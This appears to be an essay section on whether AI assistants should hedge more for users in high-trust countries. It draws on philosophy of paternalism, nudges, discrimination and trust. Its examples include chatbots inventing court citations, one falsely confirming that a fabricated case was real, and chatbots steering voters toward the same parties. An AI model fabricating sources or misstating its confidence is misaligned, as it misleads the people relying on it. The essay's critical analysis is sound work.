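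An assistant set to hedge more in high-trust countries might have warned the employee who used it, but the warning wouldn't have reached the parents and politicians who read the report, because the employee would hardly have copied "I may be wrong" into an official document. Readers had reason to trust the report because it came from their municipality, and most probably didn't know that AI was involved. In this way, high institutional trust could make AI errors more harmful even where people are wary of AI. The remedy is for the institution to check its references.

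The Netherlands is another country with high social trust. Before the parliamentary election in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. It had tested four chatbots, and they recommended the same two parties more than half the time, largely regardless of the voter's views. This is good evidence that the advice was poor, but it doesn't show how many Dutch people asked a chatbot how to vote, or how many followed the advice.

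Similar errors have happened where fewer people trust each other. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. In Brazil, where social trust is very low, the body that oversees judges investigated a federal judge the same year over a ruling that cited invented precedents, which he blamed on a member of his staff.

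In the Norwegian, American and Brazilian cases, busy professionals needed references, an assistant supplied convincing ones, and nobody looked them up before the document went out. The lawyers and the judge made this mistake even though they worked in societies with low social trust. In all three cases, a link that either opened the cited source or failed to open would probably have been more useful than a general expression of doubt.

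Counting the known cases of AI-written reports with invented sources wouldn't show which country has the bigger problem, because the public hears only about discovered cases. Suppose officials in two countries each use AI to write 100,000 reports. In the first country, 200 reports contain invented sources, and journalists discover 10% of them. In the second, 400 do, but journalists discover only 2%. The public hears about 20 cases in the first country and eight in the second, although the second has twice as many.

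High-trust countries may well resemble the first one. Norway has strong rules on public access to documents and local newspapers that check what municipalities publish. A case like Tromsø's could therefore reflect good scrutiny as much as careless reliance. Court cases are also likely to be overrepresented everywhere, because the other side in a lawsuit has a strong motive to look up the citations.

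### European law

The European Union's AI Act treats overreliance the same way in more and less trusting countries. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules don't normally cover an ordinary chat about painkillers.

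The Act also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. As passed in 2024, it required companies and public bodies that supply or use AI to take steps to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission set out to soften this duty in the same package of amendments. Literacy rules are aimed at organisations, so they could reach an official about to publish references that nobody has opened.

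## Honesty, paternalism and treating people by nationality

Even if extra hedges in India prevented more mistakes than they caused, a country-level setting that added them would be hard to defend. The developer would be understating its assistant's confidence to Indian users, without asking them, for what it believed was their own good. True warnings, links to sources and optional pauses are much easier to justify.

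### Honesty

An assistant misleads its user if it is 95% sure of an answer but words it as though it were 70% sure. Suppose the user in Mumbai takes a medicine without checking when the assistant's answer seems at least 80% likely to be right, and otherwise walks to a pharmacy to check. The exaggerated doubt sends her to the pharmacy, when accurate wording would have led her to take the medicine. Of every 100 people who go, about 95 will find that the assistant was right, and five will avoid a mistake.

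That might be worthwhile if the mistake could be fatal. But accurate wording would have let her make that decision herself, for instance by refusing to take anything unless the answer was 99% certain. She can't weigh the risk sensibly if the developer has given her the wrong odds.

An assistant that says it is 70% sure when its estimate is 95% makes a false statement. A vaguer hedge is less obviously dishonest, because "I may be wrong" is true of almost every answer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, distinguishes lying from deceiving someone with a true statement, which a speaker can do by knowing what false conclusion the listener will draw. If the assistant adds "I may be wrong" only because the user is in India, it still deceives her, because she will think the doubt is about ibuprofen.

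A developer that adjusted an assistant's wording by country would know that the assistant was understating its confidence. The developer's knowledge matters because some people doubt that a machine can lie at all, since a liar has to believe something other than what they say. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) accepts that AI systems lack the motives and commitments of a moral agent, but notes that people can trust a system by trusting those who built it.

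A supporter can answer that honesty depends on what the listener understands from the words. This is a good argument for wording hedges differently in different languages, so that all readers correctly judge how sure the assistant is. Japanese readers, for instance, tend to discount hedges, and the wording could allow for that.

The supporter might try to extend this to trust. Perhaps a trusting user treats an answer as certain when she hears "95%", and as 95% likely when she hears "70%". Exaggerating the doubt would then leave her with the right belief about the medicine.

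But unlike the reader of a mistranslated hedge, this user understands what the assistant says. She thinks it is more reliable than it claims to be. The developer would be giving her a false belief about the assistant's confidence in the hope of offsetting her mistake about its reliability. A doctor who tells an optimistic patient that a 5% risk is 30% does the same thing, and few patients would call that honest.

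The correction is also likely to be inaccurate, because the developer would need to know how far each user rounds up a stated probability, and surveys of trust don't measure that. About a quarter of Indians in the Melbourne survey weren't willing to trust AI, and many of them would presumably take "70%" to mean 70%. If the practice became known, Indian users couldn't tell an adjusted 70% from a real one.

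Dworkin's entry treats lying as wrong unless something outweighs it, so a supporter could still defend an exaggeration that prevented deaths. But an assistant can usually encourage the same caution honestly, by describing the stakes. When answering a question about a drug, for example, it could say that it is fairly sure, but that a mistake could damage the liver, so the user should check the leaflet. This gives the user a reason to demand more certainty without misstating how sure the assistant is.

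Even researchers who favour adapting an assistant to its users' trust reject this kind of deception. *Adjust for Trust* opposes manipulating users by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs, and encourages developers to tell users that the assistant is estimating their trust. One of its experiments is somewhat inconsistent with this position, because participants were told that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. The paper's use of counter-arguments is a better model, since they can give people real reasons to doubt an answer.

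### What counts as paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to protect other people, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an essay from 1972, takes this principle as its starting point. In his later encyclopedia entry, Dworkin suggests that one party acts paternalistically towards another when what it does meets three conditions:

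1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person has not consented.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare, or promote their interests or values.

Extra information usually doesn't meet the first condition. On Dworkin's account, a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with smokers' liberty, and a link to a medicine's leaflet is no different. One exception is telling patients things about their condition that they have asked not to know.

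Friction interferes more. If an app makes the user in Mumbai type her own guess before showing her an answer, it imposes a condition on her, which Dworkin counts as interference. A ten-second pause that she can skip barely interferes.

Secretly lowering a user's trust is the clearest case of paternalism of the three. Dworkin counts lying to people, and withholding information they have a right to, as plain examples of interference. The user also can't consent or object to something she doesn't know about.

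The third condition concerns motive. If a developer added hedges in India because it feared lawsuits there, that wouldn't be paternalism by this definition, but the developer also couldn't defend the hedges as being for the user's own good. In practice, companies probably have both motives, and users can't easily tell which matters more.

### When paternalism might be justified

Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A passer-by who cannot warn him may hold him back. *Soft paternalism*, a view associated with the philosopher Joel Feinberg, allows this in order to find out whether the man knows what he is doing. If he knows about the damage and freely chooses to cross, the passer-by must let him go. *Hard paternalism* sometimes allows the passer-by to stop him anyway.

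A user who doesn't know that assistants make mistakes is like the man at the bridge. But the passer-by may use force only because he can't explain the danger to the man, who in Dworkin's version speaks only Japanese. An assistant can explain its weaknesses to almost any user in a language they understand. Soft paternalism therefore supports telling people how often the assistant is wrong, and about what, and then respecting their decision. It doesn't support exaggerated hedges for people who already know, like the graduate students in Pal and colleagues' study.

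Hard paternalism could go further and justify discouraging even well-informed users from relying on an assistant's answers about drug doses, because a wrong dose can be fatal. That is plausible, but the drug is as dangerous in Norway as in countries where trust is lower, so this would not justify treating users differently by nationality.

Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. *Weak paternalism* permits interference only when people choose a poor way to get what they want. For example, a wrong answer about medicine defeats the purpose of someone with a fever who wants to get better. But someone who would rather risk a bad dinner than spend five minutes checking a recipe has made no such mistake. Slowing him down for his own good would require *strong paternalism*, which permits overruling what people value.

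A country-level setting also interferes with more people than it protects, which Dworkin calls *impure paternalism*. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. Extra hedges in answers to Indian users would similarly burden those who are already careful in order to protect those who aren't, and the developer couldn't justify the hedges to the careful users as being for their own good.

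### Interfering with what people believe

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with people's inquiries to improve what they believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991, using rules like those by which judges often keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors, who might give them too much weight. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, sets out a later definition by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims at least partly to make them better informed.

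Failing to consult people matters because, as *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains, it removes their agency from the decision. Most people accept this when schools choose a curriculum without asking the children, but the user in Mumbai is an adult.

Bullock describes four ways to interfere with an inquiry: disclosing unwanted information, withholding information, deceiving and coercing. One of her examples of deception is a tutor who falsely leads students to expect a surprise exam so that they revise. An exaggerated hedge is much like that, because it also uses a false impression to make people do extra work.

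Lowering trust by nationality is much less like the rule about juries. Courts publish their rules of evidence and apply them to jurors of every background, while the user in Mumbai doesn't know that the developer has a rule for people like her. Jurors are also deciding what happens to somebody else, who has a right to a fair trial, whereas she is deciding what to do about her own fever.

Exaggerated hedges may not leave people better informed, because most would be attached to correct answers. A user who asks a pharmacist will probably end up with the right answer with or without the hedge, but one who has nobody to ask will be less sure of something true.

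A developer might therefore defend the hedges by pointing to users' health rather than their knowledge. But Bullock shows that if true beliefs matter only because they make people's lives go better, then keeping people misinformed could also be justified whenever it did them good. Her examples include official claims in the United States that crack cocaine was "instantly addictive". If such exaggerations kept people away from drugs and did no harm, a paternalist who cared only about welfare could not object to them. True beliefs might instead be valuable in themselves, but Bullock finds it implausible that this would justify interfering with a competent adult.

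Lowering users' trust also poses a practical problem. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that interfering with people's beliefs about one thing can distort their reasoning about others, because pieces of evidence interact. Suppose the user in Mumbai sees so many hedged answers about medicine that she stops taking the assistant seriously on the subject. She may then ignore a correct warning about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, or switch to a less accurate assistant that sounds more certain.

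Joshi concludes that someone who interferes can avoid such effects only if they are exceptionally well placed to know what evidence the other person has. A developer that knows only the user's country is very poorly placed to know this. It doesn't know whether she is a nurse or has already read the leaflet, or what happened the last time she followed the assistant's advice.

### Nudges

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend a milder kind of paternalism. They argue that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that whoever arranges their choices should nudge them towards what they want. A nudge predictably changes how people behave without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and so is enrolling employees in a pension scheme they can easily leave.

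Warnings and reminders are nudges too, so a supporter might describe a country-level setting as another nudge, since users could still follow any answer they liked. But Dworkin's entry records several objections to nudges, and these apply more to some of the tools an assistant might use than to others.

One complaint is that people often don't know they are being nudged. In one experiment, a picture of a pair of eyes above an office coffee machine led people to pay for their coffee more often, although most of those asked either hadn't noticed the picture or hadn't connected it with paying. A hedge is easier to notice, but the user in Mumbai who reads "I may be wrong" has no reason to suspect that the assistant added it because of her country.

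Dworkin suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew about it, and it would then stop working. A pause before drug doses would probably pass this test, because the app could say, "We ask everyone to wait ten seconds here, because people tend to rush," and the pause would still give users time to think. An exaggerated hedge would fail, because Indians would stop believing it if the assistant explained that it tells them it is less sure than it is.

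Critics also object to nudges that exploit bad reasoning. Automatic pension enrolment works partly because people tend to leave things as they are, which is not a reason to save. By this standard, links and counter-arguments are good tools because they give the user reasons, and a pause at least gives her time to consider them. A false hedge fails the standard because it only appears to give her a reason.

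Before some sharp bends, engineers paint road markings closer together so that drivers feel they are going faster than they are, and slow down. Hardly anyone minds this illusion. Critics of the proposal therefore have to explain why it is acceptable to mislead drivers for their safety but not users.

One difference is that the painted lines are at the bend, where the danger is, and they affect every driver who passes and protect other road users too. A setting that worked the same way would make the assistant more cautious about dangerous questions in every country. The lines also contain no words, whereas people ask an assistant questions because they want to know the answers.

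### Three replies to the charge of paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein point out that choices always have to be arranged in some way. A cafeteria, for example, has to put the fruit somewhere. An assistant likewise has to word its answers somehow, and readers take an unhedged answer as a confident one. So a developer that leaves hedges out is still responsible for how that affects users' trust.

Some wordings are still better than others. Developers can match an assistant's wording to its estimate of its own accuracy, whereas a cafeteria has no correct shelf for fruit. If the estimate is 95%, wording that conveys 95% is better justified than wording that conveys 70%. The estimate may be poor, especially in languages with less text online, but then the developer should improve it or admit that the assistant can't tell how reliable its answers are.

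Another defence is that users would endorse the help if they thought about it. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes cases where a person is mistaken by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from cases where she is mistaken only by somebody else's. Someone who wants to learn to write but keeps letting an assistant write for him falls short of his own standard, and might well be grateful for a reminder.

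This is a good reason to offer help that people can accept. It is a weaker reason to impose help on people who haven't asked for it, because a company can easily imagine an ideal user who agrees with the company. The user's endorsement should also apply to what actually happens. The user in Mumbai might welcome a warning whenever an answer is likely to be wrong, but object to one she gets because she is Indian.

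Finally, developers may owe users some protection because they invited users to rely on their assistants. Manzini and colleagues describe how inflated marketing and human-like behaviour can lead people to expect too much of an assistant. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which is about people in emotional distress, treats complying uncritically with a user's request as a failure of the duty of care. But it warns that overly restrictive answers lead people to give up on an assistant or find ways around it.

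Companies do have a duty to correct misplaced trust in their assistants, but mainly by no longer causing it. If advertising makes people in India overestimate an assistant, the company should correct the advertising. Inviting trust also brings a duty of honesty. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a philosophical tradition in which anyone who invites trust by giving advice should be sincere, honest and conscientious. It lists honesty about the limits of one's knowledge among the virtues of a trustworthy AI agent. An assistant that exaggerates those limits is being dishonest.

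### Nationality as evidence of gullibility

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because of statistics about a group they belong to. It doesn't require dislike of the group. Car insurers do it when they charge young drivers more because young drivers have more accidents. A developer would do it by making its assistant hedge more with Indian users because Indians, on average, say they trust AI more.

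A common objection is that people deserve to be treated as individuals. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued in *"We Are All Different"* (2011) that this can't mean avoiding statistics altogether. Even judging someone by their own past relies on the generalisation that people tend to behave as they have before. On his account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include facts about groups.

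A country-level setting does badly by that standard, because a conversation often contains much better evidence than nationality. The user in Mumbai might say that she is a pharmacist, ask for a source, or point out a mistake in the previous answer. A fixed national rule would ignore all of this. The setting looks better at the start of a conversation, when the assistant may know little except where she is, but even then it would rely on weak evidence, because answers to trust surveys overlap so much between countries.

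The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson sets a different standard in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, which involves giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used it to shape their lives, and not treating them as though they were less able to make their own choices. On this view, guessing from a person's location that she believes whatever a machine tells her is more insulting than guessing that she would like temperatures in Celsius, because only the first is a guess about her judgement.

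Many people accept age limits, even though some 17-year-olds are more sensible than some adults. Age limits are easier to justify than treating people differently by nationality, partly because everyone who reaches adulthood was once below them, so they treat people much the same over a lifetime. Most people keep their nationality for life. If an assistant hedged more for users from high-trust countries, a user from one of them would get the same extra hedges at 60 as at 20, even if she had outgrown any credulity.

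The insult is worse in India because of its colonial history. Mill spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of the country. *On Liberty* excludes societies he considered backward from its principle of liberty, and he thought despotism was legitimate in them if it aimed to improve them. If a foreign company secretly decided that Indians were too trusting to be told how sure its assistant was, it would be making a much smaller decision on a similar basis.

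### Does equal treatment leave unequal harm?

Supporters can reasonably reply that if people in one country accept more wrong answers, giving everyone the same assistant will harm those people more. Treating people identically isn't always fair. Doctors, for example, offer some genetic tests more readily to people whose ancestry puts them at higher risk, and patients generally benefit.

The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors have measured the risks that lead them to offer a test, but nobody has yet shown that Indians accept more of an assistant's mistakes than Norwegians do. A patient can also refuse the test, and the doctor can offer it without misstating her risk.

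The same rule can also help some groups more than others. Suppose Indians accept 80% of an assistant's wrong answers and Norwegians accept 65%, and a warning on doubtful answers halves both rates. The rates fall to 40% and 32.5%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. Indians gain more, although the developer has treated everyone alike. A real warning might not reduce both rates by the same proportion, but it could still narrow the gap.

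If some of the harm comes from worse answers in Hindi or Marathi, or about local matters, the developer should improve those answers and flag the doubtful ones in the meantime. The assistant's lower reliability would justify treating those languages and subjects differently, and the developer wouldn't have to assume anything about the people asking.

Lowering trust could also increase inequality. Manzini and colleagues note that distrust of AI may be concentrated in particular groups, such as older people or communities that past technologies have harmed, which could then miss out on its benefits. A developer that deliberately made people in poorer countries more doubtful would risk creating such a gap. Someone who rejects a correct answer in a village without a doctor may have no other source of advice, while a person in Oslo can probably ask a doctor.

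### Who decides how much trust is too much?

Whether people trust AI too much depends on how reliable the assistant is on the questions they ask and on what else they could consult, so a country's average trust score can't show it. The right level might be close to the Indian average, close to the much lower Finnish one, or somewhere in between. A developer that treats the Indian score as the problem is assuming that the Finnish level is the norm.

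Developers know more than anyone about how often their assistants are wrong. But Manzini and colleagues note that companies have commercial aims that may conflict with users' interests, and that users can't easily see what an assistant is built to do. A company might lower trust where it fears lawsuits and leave it high where it wants more customers. A company that knows its assistant's error rates has good reason to publish them, but it has no particular authority to decide how much Indians should trust the assistant.

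Governments have a better claim than developers to make rules for their citizens, but they also have their own interests. A government might want people to doubt a foreign assistant and trust a domestic one, or to doubt any assistant that discussed corruption. If developers let governments ask for extra doubt on chosen subjects, some governments would use this to censor quietly. It would be safer to limit such requests to fields with clear risks and independent experts, such as medicine, and to publish them.

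Academic researchers aren't neutral judges either. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on Western philosophical accounts of trust, that most policy frameworks for trustworthy AI come from North America and Europe, and that authors from other backgrounds might have made different recommendations.

### Well-placed trust

People need trust to get almost anything done, but the proposal treats high trust mainly as a danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* observes that without trust we would know very little, because nobody can gather and verify all the information they use. The user in Mumbai couldn't test the tablets herself, so she trusts the manufacturer, the pharmacist and the people who wrote the leaflet.

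The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the amount of trust is the wrong thing to aim at. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if it is well placed. More suspicion would have helped the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their money, but it would have worsened the mistake of some parents in Britain and Germany, who put their children at risk of measles by distrusting the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

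O'Neill also explains why polls are a poor guide. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures describe attitudes to whole professions, but in practice people judge particular cases, so someone who trusts doctors in general may distrust one who has treated her badly. Likewise, an Indian who says in a survey that she is willing to trust AI may distrust a particular answer.

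People also don't always act on what they tell pollsters. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), from her BBC lectures, O'Neill notes that people who claim to distrust the drug industry or food producers mostly keep buying their products, even when they could choose something else. When people have no alternative, she adds, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Usage figures for AI assistants are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a person who asks an assistant about every illness may trust it or may just live far from a doctor.

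In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill advises "trustworthiness before trust". Institutions should deserve trust and give people evidence they can use to judge whether they do. She complains that official systems of accountability often fail to provide such evidence. Medical consent forms, for example, may protect a hospital from lawsuits but be incomprehensible to the patients who sign them. A disclaimer under every AI answer has the same weakness, because it may help protect the company but doesn't tell the user which answers to check.

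O'Neill isn't entirely consistent about polls. She doubts that they show much about whom people really trust, but she also cites polls showing falling trust as a sign that accountability has gone wrong. Her main point, that people can place trust well only if they have usable evidence, doesn't depend on polls.

Manzini and colleagues apply a similar idea to assistants. They argue that users have good reason to trust an assistant when they have evidence that it is competent and aligned with their values and interests. Users need the same evidence about the company behind it. Suppose an assistant books a holiday with a hotel that has paid for priority. The assistant may have been competent, but it wasn't serving the user. She could learn this from "this hotel paid to appear first" but not from "I may be wrong".

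Manzini and colleagues say this evidence has to come from several places. Developers should test how people respond to the assistant's design, since a friendly manner can encourage too much trust. They should publish the results and have people who didn't build the system examine it. Regulators and outside auditors should check the companies' claims and give users a way to complain. None of this can remove all uncertainty, as Manzini and colleagues acknowledge, but it gives users better grounds for trust than the company's word.

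High trust can be reasonable in one country and unreasonable in another. In a country where a regulator tests medical assistants properly, people have good reason to rely on them more. A developer that saw only the high survey score might add hedges where people had the best grounds for trust.

An individual answer can also provide evidence. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI agents should be able to give the evidence for a conclusion and say when it would no longer hold. For the two painkillers, the assistant could say that the combination is safe for most adults at ordinary doses, but not for someone with a stomach ulcer or kidney disease unless a doctor agrees. The user in Mumbai can check whether either exception applies to her. Stating these exceptions is more useful than expressing general doubt, and the user in Oslo needs to know them just as much.

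### Conditions that would weaken the objections

A developer that still wanted a country-level setting could make it more acceptable by announcing it, letting users switch it off, asking them first, or leaving the decision to public bodies in that country. The table compares the effects of these options.

| Condition | Exaggerated doubt | Paternalism | Treatment by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
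| Disclosure | Ends the secrecy, and probably most of the effect | Lets users object | Makes the unequal treatment visible but not fairer |
| User control | Leaves the default misleading | Helps users who find the control | Helps only those who switch it off |
| Consent | Acceptable if users understand what they are choosing | Removes most of the objection | Removes it if everyone gets the same choice |
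| Local public decision | Doesn't make a false statement true | Gives the rule more legitimacy, but overrules those who disagree | Weakens it, since the country sets its own rule |

A good test of any setting is whether it would still work once users were told about it. Dworkin's entry cites a study of choices about end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned why it was there. A pause or a request to check a source would probably also still work if users were told the reason for it. But a notice saying "we exaggerate our doubts in your country" would defeat the purpose of exaggerating them. Putting the notice in the terms of service might preserve the effect, but only because few people would read it.

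A switch would help people who knew about it and cared enough to use it, but most would probably keep the default, as people usually do. The default therefore has to be defensible on its own, so its wording should match the assistant's confidence. Users could then choose more or fewer prompts and pauses.

Consent is the best of the four because the assistant asks the person concerned instead of guessing from their nationality. Someone who is often late may set her own watch ten minutes fast. If her husband does it without telling her, he deceives her, even if she catches more trains. An assistant could avoid this kind of deception by asking each user, in Oslo as well as Mumbai, one short question, "Would you like me to remind you to check medical answers?"

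People have to be able to understand the question. O'Neill recalls doctors in American television dramas shouting, "Doctor, have you consented her?", as though consent were something that doctors did to patients. A user who clicks "accept" under 40 pages of terms hasn't meaningfully agreed to a lower estimate of the assistant's confidence. People may also choose badly, as the health workers in Rajasthan might have done by picking the chatbot style that misled them most. Telling them how often each style had misled people would help them choose better and still leave the choice to them.

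A public decision makes the most sense where one person's mistake affects others or where individuals can't judge the risk. India's drug regulator could, for example, require every assistant to name a medicine's main dangers and say when to see a doctor. *Adjust for Trust* asks designers to follow the ethical standards of the place where users live, and a published rule would give them a definite standard. Indians could also challenge the rule in court or vote for a government that would change it, which they can't do with a setting chosen abroad.

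Public approval would be hard to interpret. Dworkin's entry describes experiments in which people on the left supported nudges when the examples had left-wing aims and opposed the same nudges when the examples had right-wing aims, while people on the right did the reverse. A poll might therefore measure what Indians think of whoever proposed the rule. A regulator could learn more by showing people the warnings, explaining their purpose, and asking whether they would want them on their own questions.
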